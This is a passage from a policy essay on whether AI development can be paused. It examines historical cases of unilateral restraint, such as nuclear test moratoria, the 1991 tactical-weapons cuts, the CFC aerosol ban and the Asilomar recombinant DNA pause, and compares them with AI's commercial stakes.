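The offer in the second row would best show whether China is trying to catch up or would accept limits under some conditions, and the United States could make it without slowing down first. If the offer kept every chip control in place, a Chinese refusal would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might be objecting to the controls and not to the limit. Long negotiations would also be ambiguous, because a country that was stalling and a country worried about cheating would both argue over details.

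Slower Chinese progress would not be clear evidence of restraint either. Chinese developers could fall behind because they have lost access to rented chips, or because American companies are releasing fewer models for them to copy. A written limit on training would be better evidence, as would a company leaving available chips idle.

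## What happened when one state stopped first

Neither the United States nor China has stopped AI development, so nobody knows how the other would respond if one did. States have stopped work on other technologies while their rivals were free to continue, and six cases between 1958 and 1991 give some idea of what can happen. Rivals followed in three of them, at least for a time. Whether a rival followed doesn't by itself settle whether stopping was wise, because a rival can follow and then cheat, and a stop can do good even if nobody follows.

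### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn. All three had stopped by early November, after talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva.

No treaty bound the states that stopped testing nuclear weapons. Each gave up the chance to prove new warhead designs, and the world got less radioactive fallout. The right instruments could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere, but experts disagreed about whether anyone could tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

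The pause lasted nearly three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning, and within about two months it had exploded more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and there were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The pause therefore postponed some of the fallout and prevented less of it than its length suggests. The Soviet Union gained a few months' head start by preparing in secret.

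The damage to trust lasted longer. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites the memoirs of Jack Matlock, an American ambassador to Moscow. Matlock recalled that many of President Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times and kept to it for about 18 months. The United States continued testing throughout. A secret paper for the Communist Party's Central Committee, published in translation by the Wilson Center (1986), reported 23 American tests by December 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported 24, of which Washington had announced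 20.

The moratorium was hard to defend at home. A US analysis kept at the Reagan Library says Gorbachev went on television to reassure citizens who had written to him about the risk. The Central Committee paper noted the moratorium's political value but warned that further abstention "might cause harm to our security". The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

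American officials gave several reasons for refusing:

- As long as the country relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, it had to test them, according to a December 1985 statement from the Reagan Library (1985).
- Some tests served research on Reagan's planned missile defence in space.
- Reagan believed that the Soviet Union had finished its own tests before stopping, so a mutual halt would leave the United States behind.
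- Nobody could be sure of detecting every Soviet test.

The last reason was probably not decisive, because the United States still declined when the Soviet government offered on-site inspections (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Americans were in the middle of a large programme of new nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. It also didn't help that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only one day before announcing the moratorium to the world. Matlock thought Soviet leaders gave such short notice when they expected no agreement.

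Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear testing, though relations were improving for other reasons too. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they measured explosions together at each other's test sites. Two treaties from the 1970s that capped the size of explosions took effect in 1990.

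Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year moratorium, much like the one the United States had declined to join six years earlier. By then the Cold War was over and the American weapons programme was largely complete. Members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests for a year, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since. A rival's refusal in one year is therefore weak evidence of what it will do a few years later, though anyone relying on a change of mind might have to wait a long time.

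### Eight days in 1991

The most successful of the six cases began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but promised to go ahead regardless. Gorbachev replied eight days later with matching cuts and his second moratorium. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, replied the next day.

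The speed is less surprising given what both governments wanted. In August 1991 hard-liners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and Bush worried about who controlled thousands of small warheads across a country that was falling apart. Moscow had the same worry, especially about Central Asia and the Caucasus, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. The Los Angeles Times article *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported that Gorbachev had been urging many of these steps for years, and that his new defence minister had proposed a ban on tactical nuclear weapons in September, at most a few weeks before Bush's announcement.

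Stopping also required little sacrifice, because conventional explosives could by then do almost everything short-range nuclear weapons were for. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles, then worth about $263 million. Some senior Soviet officials still doubted that Bush was sincere, and Gorbachev's team had to persuade them. So Bush's announcement probably affected the outcome, or at least its date, but the Soviet government already wanted to make similar cuts.

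Neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and no treaty made the cuts legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the United States implicitly kept the right to put its naval weapons back on ships in a crisis. Moscow did not take every step that Bush proposed. Even so, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction ever in so short a time.

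Gorbachev's reply mattered more for safety than Bush's first move. The warheads most likely to fall into the wrong hands were Soviet, and Bush could not secure them by withdrawing American ones. If Gorbachev had ignored him, the United States would have saved some money and lost little, but the main danger would have remained.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. His science advisers had told him that germs were slow, unreliable and unpredictable on the battlefield. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. It destroyed its biological stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

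In 1971 the Soviet Union publicly dropped its insistence on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons and accepted a separate biological one, as Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and possession of biological weapons.

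The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly expanded its biological weapons work, which had used germs found in nature since about 1928. Between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided on a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. The new work began in about 1972, just as the country was promising to give up such weapons.

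The Soviet programme grew to five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them disguised as civilian. It violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and the West learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to stop.

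The Soviet case is the best historical support for the claim that a rival will sign any agreement and carry on. It is less clear that Nixon's decision had much effect on what the Soviet Union did. Zilinskas examines three influences on the Soviet decision: the threats its leaders saw abroad, the way the military chose new weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology, which led scientists to promote genetic engineering to the generals to get funding for it. All three would have been present even if Nixon had kept the American weapons.

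Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped, in which case they were not really deciding whether to follow. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The US government later publicised the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. But the head of a Russian research institute later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did.

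The American decision to stop seems unlikely to have made the world less safe. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. The convention also gave other governments a reason not to acquire such weapons. That mattered because the CIA had judged in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire some biological or chemical weapons. But the convention may have made Western governments slower to suspect that the Soviet Union was cheating. On balance, stopping probably did some good, even though the Soviet violation was one of the worst of any arms treaty.

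### An airliner and the spray can

The other two cases are civilian. In March 1971 Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner after the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic booms, and some scientists feared for the ozone layer. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the market to its rivals.

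The rivals openly continued. Britain and France's Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried them for about seven months. But these aircraft replaced only a small part of what Boeing had planned to build. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines, while supporters of the American aircraft had expected to sell hundreds.

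That doesn't prove that the cancellation kept hundreds of supersonic aircraft from flying. Fuel became expensive in 1973, and many countries, including the United States, banned supersonic flights over land, so Boeing might also have sold very few aircraft. Either way, the market that the United States gave up was worth little, and few of the people who warned about losing the race had foreseen that.

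Stopping first worked better with aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosols and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans around the same time, while the European Community asked its members only for a 30 percent cut. Countries did not agree on global limits until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nine years after the American ban.

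The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other gases, which were often cheaper. Governments could check on each other fairly well using production and trade figures. World production of the main CFCs fell for some years, then rose again as more of them were used in refrigeration, foams and cleaning. Even so, each tonne that Americans did not release spared the ozone layer a little damage, whatever Europe did.

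The ban's contribution to the Montreal Protocol is uncertain. Scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which would have pushed governments towards an agreement anyway. But American CFC makers had already lost most of the aerosol market, and by 1986 they feared that the US government would restrict their other products too. They publicly supported international limits, which would also bind their foreign competitors. A country that restricts its own industry can lead that industry to lobby for restrictions on other countries' industries.

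### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea of stopping first into a method. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. It works roughly like this:

1. A state announces that it is going to take a series of steps to reduce tension.
2. It takes a small one that the rival can check and that leaves its own defences intact.
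3. It invites a reply of the rival's own choosing but does not wait for one.
4. It continues for a while even if no reply comes.
5. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates to the same degree and then offers again.

Small steps let a state test its rival at low risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete stop gains a state 6 units if its rival follows and loses it 10 if the rival doesn't, and that the chance of the rival following is 30 percent. Stopping completely has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.2. If the state starts with a tenth of the stop, it risks only 1 unit before it learns whether its rival will follow. If a rival that matches the first step goes on to match the rest, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = +1.1. The state then needs only a 14 percent chance of its rival following to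 break even, compared with 63 percent for stopping all at once.

A rival can defeat this strategy by matching the minor steps and cheating on a major one. A small step may also fail to convince anybody. Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium partly because they thought he gave up nothing by it, and Bidgood and Revill advise states to choose measures that require real sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Osgood wanted steps that were safe for the state taking them, but it is difficult to find a safe step that involves enough sacrifice to convince a rival.

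Laboratory games give the method some support. Players generally cooperate more with an opponent who announces friendly moves and then makes them. In one experiment, people cooperated more with an opponent who began making honest promises if that opponent had previously answered penalties with equal penalties. The effect soon wore off, presumably because the opponent did not respond when people exploited its promises. Osgood's last rule is meant to prevent that. But players in these games risk only a few points and don't have to consider an army or voters, as governments do.

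The usual historical example is John F. Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet press printed the speech, and within two months the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the "Kennedy experiment" and saw it as support for Osgood. But both sides had just finished enormous series of tests and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn, so it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed to the treaty.

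Larger studies have produced conflicting results. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined decades of dealings between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and concluded in 1990 that the three responded to one another in kind. But mathematical models in which each country arms in response to the other have not fitted the record of real arms races very well. States often seem to build weapons for reasons of their own, as the Soviet biologists did, and a rival's restraint doesn't remove those reasons.

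### Comparing the six

| What stopped | Could others check? | Military value | Cost of being cheated | Substitutes | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Large tests, yes; small underground ones, poorly | High | A few months' head start for the cheat | Existing warhead designs | All stopped within eight months; the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Mostly, and Moscow offered inspections | High for a country building new weapons | Moderate | Existing warhead designs | The United States carried on |
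| American tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Hardly at all | Low and falling | Low, since the United States could redeploy some | Conventional weapons | Moscow matched most cuts in eight days |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low for the United States | Possibly very high in a war | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Moscow signed a treaty in 1972 and secretly expanded |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Easily | Very little | Lost sales | Ordinary jets | Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on |
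| CFCs in American aerosols, 1978 | Fairly well | None | Very low | Pumps and other gases | A few countries at about the same time; global limits after nine years |

Verifiability does not explain the results. Moscow was quickest to match the cuts that were hardest to check, and nobody followed the United States in giving up the airliner, though anyone could see that it had. The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the results either, because every case had some form of substitute.

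A better guide to whether a rival will also stop is how much it still wants what it would have to give up. Moscow already wanted to get rid of tactical weapons before Bush spoke, while in 1985 the United States was four years into a programme that needed tests. In both cases, the evidence of what the government wanted predates the other side's offer, so we are not inferring its wishes from its response, which would be circular.

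Verification may still matter a great deal for whether a stop lasts. Inspectors might have uncovered the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s, and the two sides could then have argued over evidence instead of suspicions. Without inspections, a state can join a stop in days but may need 20 years to find out whether its rival did too.

The even split between successes and failures is not evidence of how often stopping first succeeds, because the six are well-known cases that illustrate both outcomes. Even in a random sample, three successes out of six would fit any underlying rate from about 12 to 88 percent. Other cases would change the count. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and has since dropped it. One contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study thinks it slightly slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted. The United States promised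 in 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea that year, but neither Russia nor China has made the same promise.

The cases are also biased in a way that adding more might not fix, because states stop first when they have little to lose by stopping. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless, Bush gave up weapons that his own navy wanted off its ships, and Gorbachev paused when his weapons programme had already slowed. None of the six governments thought that a rival who carried on would gain a decisive advantage. The record can therefore refute the claim that one state's restraint never influences another, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a state gives up something it badly wants.

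## Technologies that were held back

In those six cases, governments mostly stopped doing things they had little reason to continue. People who doubt that advanced AI is inevitable therefore look for technologies that somebody had strong incentives to pursue but delayed, limited or gave up. The best-known collection is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. It includes cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It excludes technologies that people dropped only because they cost too much or did not work.

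The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching existing writing, and then investigated promising ones. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint happens but not how often. Three investigations are complete, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of what restraint cost:

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|
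| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |

Most of this value would have gone to society at large. The main doubt in AI Impacts' summary of the three cases, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is how much of it any one actor could have captured. A technology that looks worth $1 trillion may have been worth closer to $10 billion to whoever had to decide whether to pursue it.

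### Geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering would use aircraft to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. But that benefit would be spread across the world. A large country acting alone would gain roughly $10 billion a year, 100 to 1,000 times less than the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for about the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little.

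Opponents have held geoengineering back mainly by preventing research. Before 2006, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained much harder. AI Impacts counted two attempts to test stratospheric particles between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, so public funders rarely paid for it, and environmental groups lobbied against each proposal. Governments therefore had no field evidence that the method was safe, which gave them a reason not to use it.

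Some people think research itself should be prevented. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, who studies geoengineering, calls anxiety about what small experiments will lead to "very well-founded".

A determined start-up can ignore such restraint. In April 2022, Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The balloons carried far too little of the gas to cool the planet, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

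Restraint has kept geoengineering from being used at any useful scale, more than 50 years after scientists first proposed it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step. It is a weaker test of whether restraint can survive strong demand, because most of the projected benefit is still decades away. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, describes coming to doubt even the research, partly out of a belief that climate change has so far done only marginal damage to human societies. A country facing much worse heat might decide differently.

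### Nuclear power

France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy has closed all its reactors. In its study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts compares how countries came to such different policies.

In the United States, opponents of nuclear power blocked individual plants but never won a national ban. But regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. As of 2023, construction on almost all of the country's reactors had begun in 1978 or earlier.

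AI Impacts estimates the losses from restricting nuclear power by supposing that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, would then save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero, and about 2,000 deaths a year would be prevented.

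The $20 saving depends on American construction costs falling a lot, for example to South Korean levels. AI Impacts cites an estimate that, at American costs, new nuclear power costs $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind costs $26 to $54. A company that chooses wind at those prices isn't giving up any savings. But the safety rules are part of the reason nuclear power costs so much, so it is hard to separate the effect of caution from the effect of cost.

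Germany and Italy are clearer cases because politicians and voters made the decision openly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close Germany's reactors, and the last shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, was about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94 percent rejected a plan to bring it back.

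These decisions show that democracies can give up a working technology for decades at considerable cost, even when the case for doing so is poor. But neighboring France kept using nuclear power, so they don't show that a technology can be withheld from everyone. Restraint may also weaken as demand grows. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which opposes new reactors, says that the industry's current revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power.

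### Infecting vaccine volunteers

A human challenge trial gives volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately exposes them to the disease. An ordinary trial enrolls thousands of people and can't finish until enough of them catch the disease by chance. A challenge trial needs far fewer people and can finish in about two months.

AI Impacts (2023) estimates that COVID-19 vaccines could have arrived two months sooner if researchers had been ready to run a challenge trial in July 2020. It values those two months by spreading American losses from the pandemic, $10 trillion to $22 trillion and 1.1 million to 1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months. Two months of losses come to $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. Multiplying the dollar figure by four and the deaths by six gives an estimate for the world.

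This method assumes that getting vaccines two months earlier would have removed two months of the pandemic. AI Impacts also compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became available, and estimates only 20,000 lives saved. Multiplying by six gives 120,000 worldwide, near the bottom of the range in the table.

The assumed starting date is a bigger problem. Before a challenge trial, researchers must grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill. AI Impacts says this usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as little as eight. If work had begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the same month the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines produced results. To save time, researchers would have had to skip most of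 the preparation, perhaps by exposing volunteers directly to sick people. AI Impacts thinks that might have saved six months, but calls the estimate very speculative. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another study's estimate of one to eight months.

Ethics boards were the main obstacle to COVID-19 challenge trials. Boards attract blame if they approve a trial that harms someone and get little credit if a trial succeeds, so they have good reason to be cautious. In the United States, researchers cannot appeal a board's decision. Some 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in the challenge trials, but the first began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

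Ethics boards have not stopped human challenge trials altogether. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, for diseases such as malaria and cholera. The drug companies' incentive to run them is also unclear. AI Impacts thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by finishing two months earlier, but in its summary of the three cases it doubts this, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. The companies also had a good alternative. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the vaccine researcher Kirsten Lyke points out that the United States managed to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine.

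### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed it, had helped invent the technique and had much to gain from using it. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

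The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with safeguards that matched the danger, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that a few should remain on hold. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar rules. According to ORF Middle East, the conference also influenced the system of biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

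The biologists delayed their work briefly and then regulated it. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and within two years it had made human insulin in bacteria. The NIH soon relaxed its rules as the early fears faded.

The people who stopped in this case wanted the technology more than those in any of the other cases. Rival laboratories gave up a head start on some of the most exciting experiments in biology, without a treaty or inspections. But relatively few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and nobody was asking them to stop for good. Many also hoped that policing themselves would keep politicians from writing stricter laws.

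### Heritable genome editing

Doctors already edit genes in some patients' cells to treat disease. When an embryo is edited, the resulting child can pass the changes on to later generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made embryo editing cheap enough for a small laboratory to attempt. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before resolving the safety questions and reaching broad agreement in society.

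In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third child followed. Other scientists condemned him for exposing healthy children to unknown risks when there were simpler ways to prevent infection. His edits also did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy.

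In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The US Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration in 2015 from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions.

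He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment shows that a widely shared norm could not stop one scientist who was willing to work in secret. But the breach did not set off a race. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and his country's health ministry called the plan premature. By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed the birth of any edited child beyond the three from He's experiment.

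Demand for heritable editing has been fairly weak, however. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Parents who wanted a taller or cleverer child would get little from present methods, since such traits depend on thousands of genetic differences. Investors may be starting to expect more. In late 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced about $30 million for research into editing embryos to prevent disease, though it said it would not go further unless the method proved safe. Heritable editing was still illegal in many countries at the start of 2026.

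### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a living cell built entirely from reversed molecules.

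In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, because immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise them. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

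Biologists disagree about the danger of mirror bacteria. John Glass says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the group could think of a countermeasure strong enough to save the biosphere. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who wasn't involved, says in the same article that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well.

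The response to mirror life has been unusually quick for a technology that does not exist. Scientists at a 2025 conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In 2026 an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created", according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*.

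The United States Government (2026) went furthest in July, when it banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. The ban allows most research done purely on computers and does not cover privately funded work. The government says stopping private work would require further action, possibly including new laws. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports criticism that the wider policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

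Scientists disagree about where to stop on the way to a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some want to prevent even work on mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. Others would continue that work because it could help produce drugs.

So far this restraint has required little sacrifice. According to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Restraint will be harder if mirror life becomes easy to make. The biologist Sebastian Oehm, quoted in Roberts's *Mirror Microbes*, expects research done for other reasons to bring it steadily closer. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror bacteria are completely safe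 and contained. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) aims to persuade every actor who could create mirror life not to, now and in future. Success would be strong evidence against the inevitability argument, because a single breach could be enough for the strategy to fail.

### Comparing demand with restraint

| Technology | Result so far | How much the people deciding wanted it |
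|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Stopped, apart from tiny private releases | Moderately; most benefits are shared or decades away |
| Nuclear power | Stopped in some countries, built in others | Strongly in some countries, less where alternatives are cheap |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Delayed, under rules that allow such trials | Unclear, because ordinary trials worked |
| Recombinant DNA | Delayed for seven months, then regulated | Very strongly |
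| Heritable genome editing | Delayed, with one known breach | Weakly so far |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet possible; known projects have stopped | Weakly so far |

Of the groups in the six cases, the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA wanted their technology most and stopped for the shortest time. Germany and Italy gave up a valuable technology for much longer, but other countries continued to use it. None of the six is a case where everyone who could build a technology, and badly wanted it, gave it up for decades.

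That is still enough to reject strong determinism. Valuable technologies do not always spread as fast as their costs and benefits would suggest, and small groups of scientists, regulators or protesters have sometimes slowed them a great deal.

### How common restraint is

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than it looks, because historians and the public remember what people built. A weapon that a government considered and dropped becomes an obscure footnote, if anyone recorded it at all. People also misread the cases they do remember. When a state gives up a technology because of the risk, they may assume it would never have worked.

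Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies being held back, though he says many need further analysis. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas thinks the record should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint on AI, though he doesn't claim that it makes such restraint easy.

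A long list can also make restraint look more common than it is. People who want to slow AI have a reason to collect examples of restraint, and they may count technologies that failed for other reasons. Maas mentions mechanised sawmills, which he says English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Sawmills were delayed, but not because anyone resisted a temptation to build them. He also suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He lists Excalibur, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among the abandoned weapons, but its tests had gone badly.

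The two errors could partly cancel, as an invented example shows. Suppose people consider 100 tempting but dangerous technologies, build 70 and hold back 30 because of the danger. If records survive for 63 of the 70 but only 10 of the 30, the apparent rate of restraint is 14 percent, less than half the true rate of 30 percent. Now suppose researchers also mistake 20 commercial or technical failures for restraint. They would count 30 technologies as held back and 63 as built, which raises the apparent rate to 32 percent. That is close to the true rate, but nobody knows how large either error is in the real record.

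A fairer count would begin with technologies that experts at some past date considered both valuable and dangerous, chosen without looking at what happened next. Researchers could then investigate why people did or didn't build each one. Old government research plans and grant applications would be a good place to start, since they also describe projects that nobody built.

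## How AI differs from technologies that were held back

Even a fair count of past restraint would be a poor guide to AI if AI differs too much from the technologies that were held back. People who think someone will build it anyway often accept much of this history but argue that AI is different. They usually point to its value, its military uses, the difficulty of checking compliance with a limit, the lack of an obvious place to stop, the lack of substitutes, and the dispute over its dangers.

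### The money at stake

During the Cold War nobody sold nuclear weapons to consumers for profit, whereas companies sell AI for programming, drug discovery and much else, as a sceptic points out in *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026). In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, natezsharpe argues for restraint but accepts that the incentives might be far stronger than those behind any technology that people have restricted so far.

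AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain roughly $10 billion a year from geoengineering. Two AI companies together already take in about ten times that a year, though revenue isn't profit. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, much of it for AI data centres.

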